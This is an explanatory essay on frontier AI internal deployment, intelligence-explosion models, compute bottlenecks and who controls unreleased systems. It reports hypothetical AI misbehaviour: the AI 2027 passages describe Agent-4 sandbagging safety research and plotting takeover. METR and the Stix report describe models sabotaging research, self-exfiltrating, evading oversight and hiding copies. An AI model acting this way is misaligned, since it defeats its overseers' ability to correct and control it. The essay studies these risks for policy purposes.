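# Cloud-hosted AI development and the possibility of superintelligence inside one company's servers

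## Why the most capable AI first exists inside one company's data centres

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems in data centres, which are large buildings full of specialised chips. Their staff often use a new system for weeks or months before any customer can. Some AI researchers and some heads of these companies expect that a system trained this way will one day become a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. It would exist first on one company's servers. People outside the company might not know about it, and the company would initially decide who controls it and who may use it.

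### Making and running a frontier model

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It begins training a new model with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a stretch of text or code. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve that prediction. After trillions of tokens, the weights hold everything the model has learned. The next stage is reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. A training run is one continuous process of pretraining or RL.

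A finished model's weights are a computer file, and anyone with that file and enough chips can run the model, which is called inference. Most frontier developers keep the file to themselves and let customers send requests to the model over the internet. The developer can therefore change the model, withdraw it or never offer it.

Both training and inference use compute, the processing capacity that engineers count in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP). Transformer's late-2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. In the same article, Josh You, an analyst at the research organisation Epoch AI, estimated that a training run of 10^27 operations would take at least 200,000 newer chips, and that OpenAI had around 500,000 chips in total at the start of 2025.

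Some developers own the buildings and the chips, as xAI does at its Colossus site in Memphis. Others rent computing capacity from a cloud provider, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4 in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The provider can see some of what its customer is doing, but the developer still normally holds the weights, and it decides when anyone else may use the model.

### From training cluster to workforce

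Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so when training ends, the developer can use the same chips to run a great many copies at once. For example, if a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, and the model needs 2×10^12 operations to produce one token, the chips can together produce up to 50 million tokens a second.

- The chips together can do 100,000 × 10^15 = 10^20 operations a second.
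- At 10% utilisation, they actually do 10^19.
- One copy writing 100 tokens a second needs 100 × 2×10^12 = 2×10^14 operations a second.
- Dividing 10^19 by 2×10^14 gives 50,000 copies running at the same time.

Every number in this calculation is an assumption. The figure for each token fits a model that uses about a trillion weights at every step, since each weight requires roughly one multiplication and one addition. Utilisation is low because chips that generate text spend much of their time fetching data from memory. The calculation leaves out the work of reading long inputs and assumes that all the chips are used for inference. The number of copies changes in proportion to these assumptions. At 10 tokens a second, the same chips would run 500,000 slower copies. If the developer kept half the chips for other purposes, the rest would run 25,000 copies at the original speed.

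A hundred tokens a second is around 75 English words, far faster than anyone types. The copies also work around the clock, seven days a week, so 50,000 of them put in as many hours as 210,000 people on a 40-hour week, before any allowance for speed. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected the clusters of about 2027 to run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. One million copies at the settings above would need twenty times the capacity.

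However, the amount of research done doesn't depend only on hours of work. Copies of one model are likely to share its blind spots, and testing their ideas about AI takes chips that could otherwise run more copies. The hardware has other uses too. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went on inference, and You thought it would be "pretty irresponsible" for the company to tie up half its chips in one run for three months. So a finished training run makes a large workforce possible, but the workforce's actual size depends on what the developer gives up in sales, experiments and training the next model.

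### Why a company might keep its best model at home

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Charlotte Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. The report, written for Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, gives two main reasons a developer might prefer this to selling access.

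One reason is the value of the AI's labour. AI researchers are a frontier developer's scarcest and most expensive staff, and a model that could do their job would let a company go from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions. Subscription income might look small by comparison. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave 2029 as his median estimate for when his own job would be fully automated.

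The other reason is competition. If developers believe that the first to reach human-level AI will take most of the market, each has an incentive to keep its best system from rivals and say little about it. Releasing the system would let competitors study and use it. The developer can still use an unreleased system to help build its successor.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that companies already behave this way. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 but didn't make it public until early 2024, a delay the report attributes to caution and commends. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT's release. These cases are evidence that developers use models before selling them, but not that any developer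 keeps its best model instead of selling it. However, one company, Safe Superintelligence, has announced that superintelligence will be its first and only product.

Developers also face pressure to release their models. Training is expensive, and the money has to come from customers or investors. Transformer reports that OpenAI could have waited another year to release a larger GPT-5, but didn't because of immediate market demand for a better model. A developer with close rivals may lose a lot by withholding its best work. One with a clear lead has more freedom to withhold it, which is awkward because that is when secrecy matters most.

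### The argument in five steps

The case for concern runs as follows, with the evidence or proposals that bear on each step.

1. **The most capable system exists first inside one developer.** The models that OpenAI and Anthropic held back from release in 2026 bear on this most directly.
2. **That system can do AI research, or a large part of it.** The main evidence is what the same two companies report about the work their models do for them.
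3. **Its research speeds up its successors.** *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, has the fullest model of such growth on one company's chips. OpenAI's proposal for a shared limit on training is a way to hold it back.
4. **Outsiders see little of this while it happens.** Staged access, monitoring of training runs, checks through cloud providers and laws on internal use would each let some outsiders see more.
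5. **So a decisive lead, or a loss of control, could arise unseen.** Two reports of 2025 on concentrated power deal mostly with the lead. The July 2026 incidents with OpenAI's internal models bear on control.

The best system starts inside one developer almost by definition, since somebody has to train a model before anybody can release it. How much this matters depends on how much progress happens before the release. If a company keeps a model internal for six months, outsiders don't see six months of progress at the usual pace of research, or five years' worth if AI has made research ten times faster. A delay that nobody would mind today could therefore become serious even if the company's habits stayed the same.

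Public data on whether models can do AI research mostly measures how much code they write. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January that AI did 90% of the programming for Anthropic's products, including its own AI. But research also involves choosing the question, judging whether a result is real and deciding which experiments get computing time. A company could automate nearly all of its programming before it automated much of that other work.

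### Where the argument comes from

The idea that AI could improve AI is older than the AI industry. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1966) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

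Good's reasoning allows for an explosion in one place or across a whole economy of competing firms. In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued over which to expect on a blog they shared, and their posts later became a book. Yudkowsky expected a fast, local jump over "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", as quoted in the later review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*. Hanson thought progress would be spread across many developers.

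Hanson's opening example in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) is an imaginary firm called UberTool, which has found a set of tools that improve one another. It plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can emerge and dominate most industries. An investor would want evidence that this could work, and the nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. In 1968 the team showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding and the team broke up. Hanson doubted that travelling forward in time to see a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much, because good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones come from a wide community of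 builders and users.

Hanson then argued that the winner of a technological race pulls far ahead when resources are unequal, when early wins make later ones easier, and when designs depend on a few crucial choices. Leaked information, shared standards and reliance on one another's inputs keep competitors close. He applied this to AI by distinguishing a system's architecture, its basic design, from its content, the many particular things it knows. If AIs improve mainly by gathering content, and developers build to common standards, the whole sector might grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. A lone winner would need many deep architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would multiply it about a million times, and Hanson thought even that "nowhere near enough". He saw little sign of such insights in AI research,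 where the same few designs kept recurring.

Hanson also distrusted the mathematics of runaway growth. Anyone can get a curve that goes to infinity by picking two things that speed each other up and leaving out everything else, including diminishing returns. In real economies, dozens of factors change together, with several such loops among them, and the result is usually still steady exponential growth. In *Foom Debate, Again*, Hanson added that many new factors have come and gone over the last few million years, but only the arrival of humans, of farming and of industry raised the overall rate of growth suddenly and permanently. The gains were spread more equally each time, and better ways of sharing innovations seem to have been the main cause. He called this record a weak guide, though better than untested theory. He thought the world should watch for a jump to growth a hundred or a thousand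 times faster within a century, but he objected to the idea that one project would have all of that growth.

Yudkowsky answered that throughout the history Hanson cited, whatever produced the improvements stayed nearly the same. Evolution produced ever more complex animals while hardly changing itself, and people produced ever better technology with the same brains. An AI that can redesign itself would improve its own ability to make improvements, so growth rates from earlier periods would be a poor guide to what follows.

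Yudkowsky illustrated the difference with computer chips. Intel's engineers used computers to design better computers, but he guessed that machines from ten years in the future would speed up their work only a little, so the feedback was weak. If the engineers are themselves software running on the chips they design, each faster chip also speeds up their research. Let y be the research time they have experienced and t the calendar time. If chip speed grows exponentially with research done, then dy/dt = e^y, and the solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at a finite date C. The first doubling of speed takes 18 months, the next 9, then 4.5, and the waits add up to 36 months. Physical limits would eventually stop the process, and Yudkowsky presented it as a simple case in which minds get faster but not smarter. On diminishing returns, he pointed out that natural selection had worked on human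 ancestors with roughly constant force and had not needed exponentially more time for each gain in intelligence.

Yudkowsky argued that two AIs of different design would each form their own concept of an apple, in effect in different languages, so they could share very little of what they knew. Hanson replied that commercial developers work much harder at compatibility than academics do. More generally, Yudkowsky objected that Hanson treated AIs as cheap people. He argued that four chimpanzees do not add up to one human, and that ten thousand researchers cannot do in a year what a hundred can do in a century. He also noted that an even race between AIs would be little comfort if they all left humanity behind.

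The industry that developed later fits neither man's picture well. Yudkowsky's scenario, as Hanson described it, could begin with one cheap machine in a basement, but frontier training takes hundreds of thousands of chips, which are hard to hide. Hanson was right that content would matter a great deal, since models learn from enormous amounts of text, and most developers now use variants of the same basic architecture. But closed developers don't share the weights that hold this content, and few companies can pay for a frontier run. On Hanson's own list, both of these favour a wide gap between first and second. Spending more does not guarantee a lead, though. Transformer reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model without gaining a marked advantage over smaller rivals, perhaps because it lacked their improvements in method. If so, some know-how stays inside the company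 that found it. A model that works only for its own developer also resembles UberTool fairly closely, and Hanson's reassurance then depends on how quickly its methods leak or rivals rediscover them.

The usual name for the feared outcome is a "decisive strategic advantage", a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A project has one when its lead in technology and other resources would let it dominate the world completely. Whether any project gains one depends largely on how the leader's head start compares with the length of the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start may finish a one-month takeoff before its rivals begin theirs, but in a ten-year takeoff the rivals will start long before the leader finishes.

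Amodei's 2024 essay moved the discussion from a single self-improving machine to a staff of them. He described a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone on a task for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies that could cooperate or work separately. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei did not think it would transform the world in days, because experiments take time, data run short, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits change slowly. More intelligence helps little when something else is the limit, just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. But he also doubted that these limits would leave such a country with little to do. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated his definition to mark the level at which AI becomes a danger to civilisation, and Fortune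 (2026) reported that he thought AI could reach that level within one to two years.

In January 2025 the evaluation group METR objected that most safety policies relied on testing a model shortly before its public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* compares this with crash tests for cars, which make sense when the danger is to the customer, whereas a powerful model can do harm before it has any customers. Thieves can steal the model's weights for as long as the file exists, even if the model is switched off. Employees can misuse the model in secret. The model itself may pursue goals that nobody intended, sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's control, possibly during training. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens need strict security long before they have a product, and METR wanted the same for AI.

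METR therefore asked developers to forecast a model's abilities before training it, test for dangerous abilities before wide internal use, and secure the weights before building something stronger. It also asked them to monitor internal use, publish their rules for deciding whether to continue, and give whistleblowers much better protection. METR still wanted tests before release, because these catch misuse by customers. It did not ask for full openness, because thieves are less likely to target a model they have never heard of.

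## The AI 2027 scenario and whether research can run away on one company's chips

The argument's third step, that an AI doing research would speed up its own successors, is hard to judge without numbers. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, supplied some. It describes month by month how one American company automates its research and reaches superintelligence in December 2027. The scenario draws on trend lines, about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, and a scenario he wrote in 2021 had anticipated $100 million training runs and American limits on chip exports. The five authors offered the story as a forecast, not a plan. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later.

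### OpenBrain and its agents

AI 2027 calls its leading AI company OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one, and puts its rivals three to nine months behind. In late 2025, OpenBrain's data centres have the computing power of 2.5 million H100s, a standard AI chip of 2024. The company uses them to train AIs that are especially good at AI research, because it expects that automating more of its own research will help it pull away from its American and Chinese rivals faster.

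The AI 2027 scenario uses an "AI R&D progress multiplier" to track how much AI speeds up algorithmic progress, meaning improvement in the methods that turn compute into performance. With a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in one week with AI help as it would in a week and a half without it. The multiplier includes the time that experiments take as well as the thinking. It excludes gains from extra chips, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of normal AI progress, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up AI progress as a whole only about fivefold.

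| Date in the story | Best internal system | Copies and thinking speed | Multiplier | Newest public model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | not given | 1.5 | Agent-1 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | not given | 3 | Agent-1-mini |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 at 30 times human speed | 4 | Agent-1-mini |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 250,000 | 10 | Agent-1-mini |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 at about 50 times human speed | 50 | Agent-3-mini |

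In March 2027 the 200,000 copies of Agent-3 do the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times. That equals 1.5 million coders at ordinary speed, and Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in the notes that this work uses only 6% of OpenBrain's compute. Research goes only four times faster, because each extra coder adds less and because Agent-3 is still poor at "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. OpenBrain then trains that skill by giving each group of a thousand copies a few hundred chips and a research problem to solve together. By June most of the human staff can't contribute much, although research would still slow by half without them.

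In AI 2027, Agent-4 arrives in September. A single copy running at human speed is a better AI researcher than any person, and each of the 300,000 copies does a year of work every week. A shortage of chips for experiments limits the overall speedup in AI research to 50 times.

Meanwhile the public sees less and less of this. OpenBrain releases Agent-1 in early 2026, when competitors catch up with its previous model, and a cheaper version late in the year. It keeps Agent-2 to itself, officially because its safety team has found that the model could probably copy itself onto other servers and survive there if it escaped. But OpenBrain also wants to concentrate on research, and it has little reason to stop and turn Agent-2 into a product while further training is still improving it. Kokotajlo and Lifland find this ironic, because safety researchers had worried for years that AI research done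 by AI inside a company would outrun everyone's understanding, and OpenBrain uses that danger as a reason not to tell the public.

In the AI 2027 scenario, about 250 people know what Agent-2 can do: 200 OpenBrain employees and 50 American officials, with a few Chinese spies among them. Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't know, because OpenBrain promised to share models with it only before deployment, which the company defined as release to customers. The public gets nothing comparable until July 2027, when OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, a cheaper and weaker version of a model it has used since March.

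The multipliers in the table give an idea of how much progress outsiders miss. If each one holds until the next, and August's is 25 as in the story, OpenBrain makes about 63 months of ordinary algorithmic progress, or more than five years' worth, in the eight months from the start of January to the end of August. The delay before Agent-3-mini comes out is only about four months, shorter than the six months OpenAI took to release GPT-4.

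OpenBrain always has a competitor, however. In February 2027 Chinese agents steal Agent-2's weights in under two hours by taking about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers. By August DeepCent, a fictional Chinese company that has absorbed the country's best researchers, is two months behind. Its AI multiplies the pace of algorithmic progress by 10, compared with 25 at OpenBrain, mainly because DeepCent has half the chips. At OpenBrain's pace, two months are worth about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. The theft therefore gives China a good copy of an old model but doesn't stop the gap in current ability from widening.

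The plot then depends on whether Agent-4 is aligned, meaning whether it has the goals its developer meant to give it. OpenBrain's training rewards success at hard tasks and can check honesty only in narrow areas, so Agent-4 learns to look honest. The safety team notices that adding random noise to the model makes it better at some safety research, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts about deception and takeover far too often, though neither finding is proof. In October a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the public first hears of Agent-4.

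The White House responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which must decide whether OpenBrain may keep using Agent-4 internally. AI 2027 has two endings, each of which begins with a six-to-four vote.

In one ending of AI 2027, the committee votes to continue. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to it, the successor wins the trust of the government and the army, and once robots can do the work of people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, the committee votes to slow down. OpenBrain brings in outside researchers, shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds from models whose reasoning people can read. The President makes the five trailing American companies sell most of their compute to OpenBrain, which then has half the world's supply. Superintelligence arrives in April 2028, and it works for its owners. By then the committee,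 which nobody elected as a body, consists of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the President, and any change to the AI's governing rules needs its approval. Some members consider making the AIs secretly loyal to themselves, and AI 2027 leaves open whether the committee ever gives up its power.

*AI 2027* describes its forecast as much less certain after 2026, when AI's effect on research begins to compound. By its estimate, 2027's progress could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from ten weeks to five years. This range matters for politics as well as engineering. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July on a plan for a "verified slowdown" between the United States and China, which would spread the move to superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. At the slow end of *AI 2027*'s range, institutions would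 have five years, about half that time, without a treaty.

### How long each doubling takes

Scenarios like AI 2027 rely on a software feedback loop in which AI improves AI software and the improved AI speeds up the next improvement, without more chips. Whether the loop keeps accelerating depends mainly on how quickly improvements get harder to find.

Let A be the level of the software, meaning how much useful research a fixed stock of chips can do with it. Let K be all the research effort so far. Suppose that

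A ∝ K^r

so that each doubling of K brings r doublings of A. If AI does all the research on the same chips, the amount of research done each month rises in step with the software:

dK/dt ∝ A

To double A, the company must multiply K by 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before. But the software doing the research is now twice as productive, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. With r = 2, for example, the next doubling needs 1.41 times as much research but takes 0.71 times as long. The doublings come faster and faster if r is above 1, but they slow down if r is below 1, even though AI is doing all the work and getting better at it.

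If the first doubling takes three months, ten doublings, which multiply A by about a thousand, take:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 4 days | 10 months |
| 1.25 | 0.87 times as long | 26 days | 17 months |
| 1 | the same | 3 months | 30 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 14 months | 74 months |

Yudkowsky's example of engineers running on their own chips is the extreme case, with an infinite r, and Hanson's complaint about curves that go to infinity is that they assume a high r. The equation at least makes the disagreement numerical. Small differences in r matter a great deal, since lowering it from 1.25 to 0.8 stretches the timeline from a year and a half to six years.

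The three months for the first doubling is an assumption. If human researchers alone would double software efficiency once a year, a company would need to start with a multiplier of 4, as OpenBrain has in March 2027, to double it in three months. Starting with a multiplier of 2 would make every time in the table twice as long.

*AI 2027* does not use this equation. It estimates how long human researchers would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shortens that time according to how much AI is helping. Its multipliers still imply a rough value of r. The multiplier goes from 4 to 10 in three months, from 10 to 25 in two, and from 25 to 50 in one, so its doubling time falls from about 2.3 months to 1.5 and then to 1. In the simple model, that pattern requires an r of roughly 2. The dates are precise only to the nearest month, so r could be well above or below 2, but the scenario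 clearly belongs near the top of the table.

The obvious way to measure r is to compare how fast software improved with how fast research effort grew. If efficiency doubled three times while total effort doubled twice, r would be 1.5. But measuring r in the real world is difficult because AI companies hired more people and bought more chips at the same time, and the extra chips caused part of the improvement. An estimate that attributes all of the improvement to researchers will be too high for a company whose chips stay the same.

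The value of r would not stay constant either. There is presumably a limit to how efficiently software can use a given chip, and progress must slow as software approaches it. *AI 2027* gives an example in which AI makes research 100 times faster. If the cost of training a GPT-4-class model had been halving every year, it would start to halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten times before it levelled off. Those halvings would take only weeks, but they could still leave one company far ahead.

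In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden started from an earlier argument by Eth and Davidson that fully automated AI research could set off such an explosion. They simulated it with a version of the equation above that economists use to study growth. The inputs are r, the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the limits of software, and the rate at which extra copies working in parallel become less useful. They gave about a 60% chance that the explosion would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten.

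By that standard, *AI 2027* is fast but not outlandish. Even if OpenBrain's multiplier stopped rising at 50 in September, the company would make about 22 years of algorithmic progress in 2027. That is about 11 years of overall AI progress, assuming half of normal progress comes from chips. Davidson and Houlden would put that in the fastest fifth of cases. They consider about three years of progress in one year more likely, which would still be enough to turn a six-month lead into a much larger one.

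### Whether labour can stand in for chips

In the equation, research depends only on better software, but experiments also need chips, so a company with a million brilliant researchers and one chip could test few of their ideas.

Economists handle this with a production function, a formula for the output that a given mix of inputs yields. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses one with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With equal weight on compute C and research labour L, and both set to 1 today, the pace of progress Y is

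Y = (½C^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ measures how well one input can replace the other. At ρ = 1 they are interchangeable. At ρ = 0 a shortage of one still slows things down, but enough of the other can always make up for it. When ρ is below zero, even an unlimited amount of the other may not be enough. As L grows without limit and C stays at 1, the labour term goes to zero and Y approaches 2^(−1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2 that is 2^5, or 32.

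| Increase in research labour, same chips | Pace at ρ = 0 | Pace at ρ = −0.2 | Pace at ρ = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6.0 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 3.8 |
| 1 million times | 1,000 | 24 | 4.0 |
| Unlimited | no limit | 32 | 4 |

Forethought likewise says that at ρ = −0.2, an unlimited supply of godlike AIs would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold. The research organisation Epoch AI concludes that if research does require both chips and labour in this way, better software can speed it up only until chips become the limit.

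OpenBrain exceeds this ceiling. Its multiplier of 50 in September 2027 would require ρ above about −0.18, and the multiplier of 2,000 that AI 2027 forecasts by the time of superintelligence would require ρ above −0.09. AI 2027 gives the shortage of chips as the reason why 15 million researchers' worth of labour achieves so little, but it must also assume that a company with enough intelligence can get around most of that shortage.

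A ceiling on research speed also slows progress after the first few months. Take r = 1.25 again, with a first doubling of three months, and suppose that research starts at four times the human pace and can't exceed 32 times. The first three doublings take about eight months, as before. From then on the workforce gets better but research goes no faster. The fourth doubling takes 2.8 months, and each later one takes 1.74 times as long as the one before, so the tenth takes more than six years. All ten take nearly 16 years, compared with 17 months without the ceiling. The company still gets its first six doublings, a 64-fold gain, in about two years, but progress slows instead of running away.

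Nearly everyone who expects a fast takeoff accepts that experiments matter. They mostly argue that the ceiling is higher than it looks. The figure of 32 comes from applying a formula fitted to companies with a few hundred or a few thousand researchers to the equivalent of millions, many of them better than any person. There is no particular reason for the benefits of better researchers to stop around the level of OpenAI's current staff. A researcher with excellent judgment runs fewer useless experiments and could move into areas that take more thought and fewer chips. In *AI 2027*'s darker ending, Agent-4 does this by working out how neural networks function internally, starting with tiny models that cost almost nothing to run.

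More importantly, better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a given model, it also halves the compute needed for an experiment on that model. In effect C grows along with the software, so the ceiling rises and the loop can continue. This reply works only if experiments on small models show what will work on large ones. Some methods that help a small model do nothing for a large one. If researchers have to test ideas on models as large as the best current one, efficiency gains tend to go into bigger models, and the number of experiments stays about the same.

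Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data on compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how readily the companies exchanged one for the other when prices changed. When they counted research compute directly, chips and labour came out as substitutes, which would let the loop continue. When they counted how many experiments at the scale of the best current models the compute could support, the two came out as complements, which would stall the loop. The choice between these models depends on whether small experiments are good enough, and the data can't settle that because they cover only four companies and the figures involve a good deal of guesswork.

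*Modeling a constant-compute automated AI R&D process* uses a model closer to the r equation and finds that the main uncertainty is the returns to research on fixed chips. Those returns should fall as systems approach the most intelligence that a given amount of compute can support, but they could stay high for some time if today's systems are far from that limit. The economists Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who doubt a rapid explosion, differ most on these returns from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Nobody can measure the returns yet, and there is no close historical parallel, so much of the dispute rests on intuition even when both sides express it in equations.

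Even a low ceiling would only partly reassure outsiders. At 30 times the normal pace, a company would make a year of algorithmic progress every 12 days. At ρ = −0.5, it could reach at most four times the normal pace, but at that speed a six-month delay before release would still hide two years of progress. That would be a serious lead, though rivals or regulators might be able to close it.

### What AI research by AI looks like so far

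The companies' own records are the natural place to look for the start of such a loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* begins with public tests, including CORE-Bench, which measures whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Reproducing a result falls far short of coming up with the idea, and Anthropic itself points out that public tests can't measure how much AI speeds up AI development. Measuring that requires evidence from inside the companies.

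The most quoted evidence of this kind is the share of Anthropic's code that its model, Claude, now writes. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* give different figures, but both report that Anthropic's staff can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so review is now the bottleneck. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up most of the time.

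Under this rule, if AI does a share p of the work instantly and people do the rest at their usual pace, the whole gets done 1/(1 − p) times as fast. Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 80% makes it five times as fast. To reach OpenBrain's multiplier of 50, AI would have to do 98% of the work, including most of the reviewing and deciding. An AI that writes 80% or 90% of the code does far less than that, because writing code is only part of research and may never have been the slowest part.

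Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in September 2026, covers more than code. By its measure, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so the exact level should be treated with some caution, but the rise is very steep. Yet the company has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. That is consistent with the 26% figure, because by Amdahl's law, research would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast even if that share had taken no time. Claude's help with the other 74% would raise the speedup, though time spent supervising Claude would lower it.

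OpenAI claimed in the same month that it had built an automated research intern, meaning a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people choose what to work on. Such a system supplies a lot of labour but little research taste, roughly the mix that gives OpenBrain a multiplier of 4 in March 2027. In September, the technology writer Ramez Naam questioned whether an intelligence explosion was under way and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat.

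The missing acceleration is consistent with *AI 2027*. In the scenario, the multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 2 around the end of the year, with the last version of Agent-1. The multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, so AI progress as a whole doesn't double in speed until about March 2027. Sceptics and believers would both have expected no sustained doubling by the summer of 2026. Their predictions differ for the first half of 2027, when the scenario has the multiplier rising from 3 to 10.

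According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three possible futures: the trend stalls, AI makes a company of 100 people as productive as one of 10,000 or more while people keep control of its direction, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic places itself on the second path and thinks a stall unlikely because it sees no flattening in the curves. But those curves, like the other evidence so far, come from years in which developers kept adding chips. They can't show whether progress would continue if models improved while the number of chips stayed fixed, as the software feedback loop assumes. A developer could learn more by keeping a research team's chips fixed, giving it better models each quarter, and recording whether the team's own improvements came faster.

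The scenario's dates are easier to test. Its authors expected AI to take over OpenBrain's programming once it could complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a skilled person years. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model of 2026, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what its tests can measure. A working year is about 2,000 hours, 125 times as long, so reaching tasks of that length would take about seven more doublings. At the recent rate of one doubling every four months, that would take 28 months, until the middle of 2028. Meeting the 80% standard would take longer still, because METR's usual figure requires a model to succeed only half the time. Reaching it by March 2027, as in the story, would require the trend to speed up sharply or Mythos's real limit to be far above 16 hours. In July 2025, three months after publication, the authors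 pushed their median date for fully automated coding back by a year and a half, though they still called 2027 a serious possibility.

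## Who would control such a system: two reports of 2025

If AI research accelerated out of control on one company's chips, someone would still give the new system its instructions, at least at first. Two reports published in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*, consider who that might be. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, by Stix and colleagues, examines who inside a developer can use an unreleased model and what could go wrong when they do. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) at the research organisation Forethought, examines how a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country.

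### Who gets to use an unreleased model

Stix and colleagues call the ability to use a model before its release "privileged access". A company might give it to all its employees, to a few teams, or only to the chief executive and a handful of others, in which case even the board of directors might not have it. Other AI systems could also have access, and might eventually be the only users. Limiting access to a few people reduces the number who could misuse the model, but leaves hardly anyone to notice if they do.

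Employees may also get a less restrained model than customers do. Developers commonly keep a "helpful-only" version for research, which complies with harmful requests that the public version would refuse. Staff may also be able to change the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each request, and an employee could use it to make the model always act in that employee's interest. Stix and colleagues mention a mild case from early 2025, when an xAI engineer seemed to confirm that Grok 3's system prompt had at one point included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Outsiders had a chance to notice because Grok 3 was a public product, but they would have no such chance with an internal model.

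"Privileged application" means how people use their access to the model. They might ask it questions, hand it part of a task, or use it as a virtual employee that runs whole projects and replaces teams. A virtual employee needs permission to read the company's code and to write and run new code. Unless the company sets limits, those permissions could extend to the model's own weights, its successor's training and the software that monitors the model. Each permission makes the model more useful, so a company in a hurry has a reason to grant them all.

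### Losing control, or keeping too much of it

Stix and colleagues describe two dangers, both of which start with a model that does AI research. In one, people lose control of the model because it is scheming, meaning it secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend.

Their example is a system given the broad task of improving AI research. It cuts the cost of training to a third, so the developers give it harder problems and more freedom. It then runs into obstacles, such as ethics reviews, legal questions and people who want to change its goal. Quietly getting around them produces better results, and training rewards results, so it also rewards the workarounds. After enough rounds, the system seeks resources and avoids oversight whatever its task. By then it may be helping to run the company's training and monitoring, which would let it hide copies of itself, sabotage safety research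 and shape its successors.

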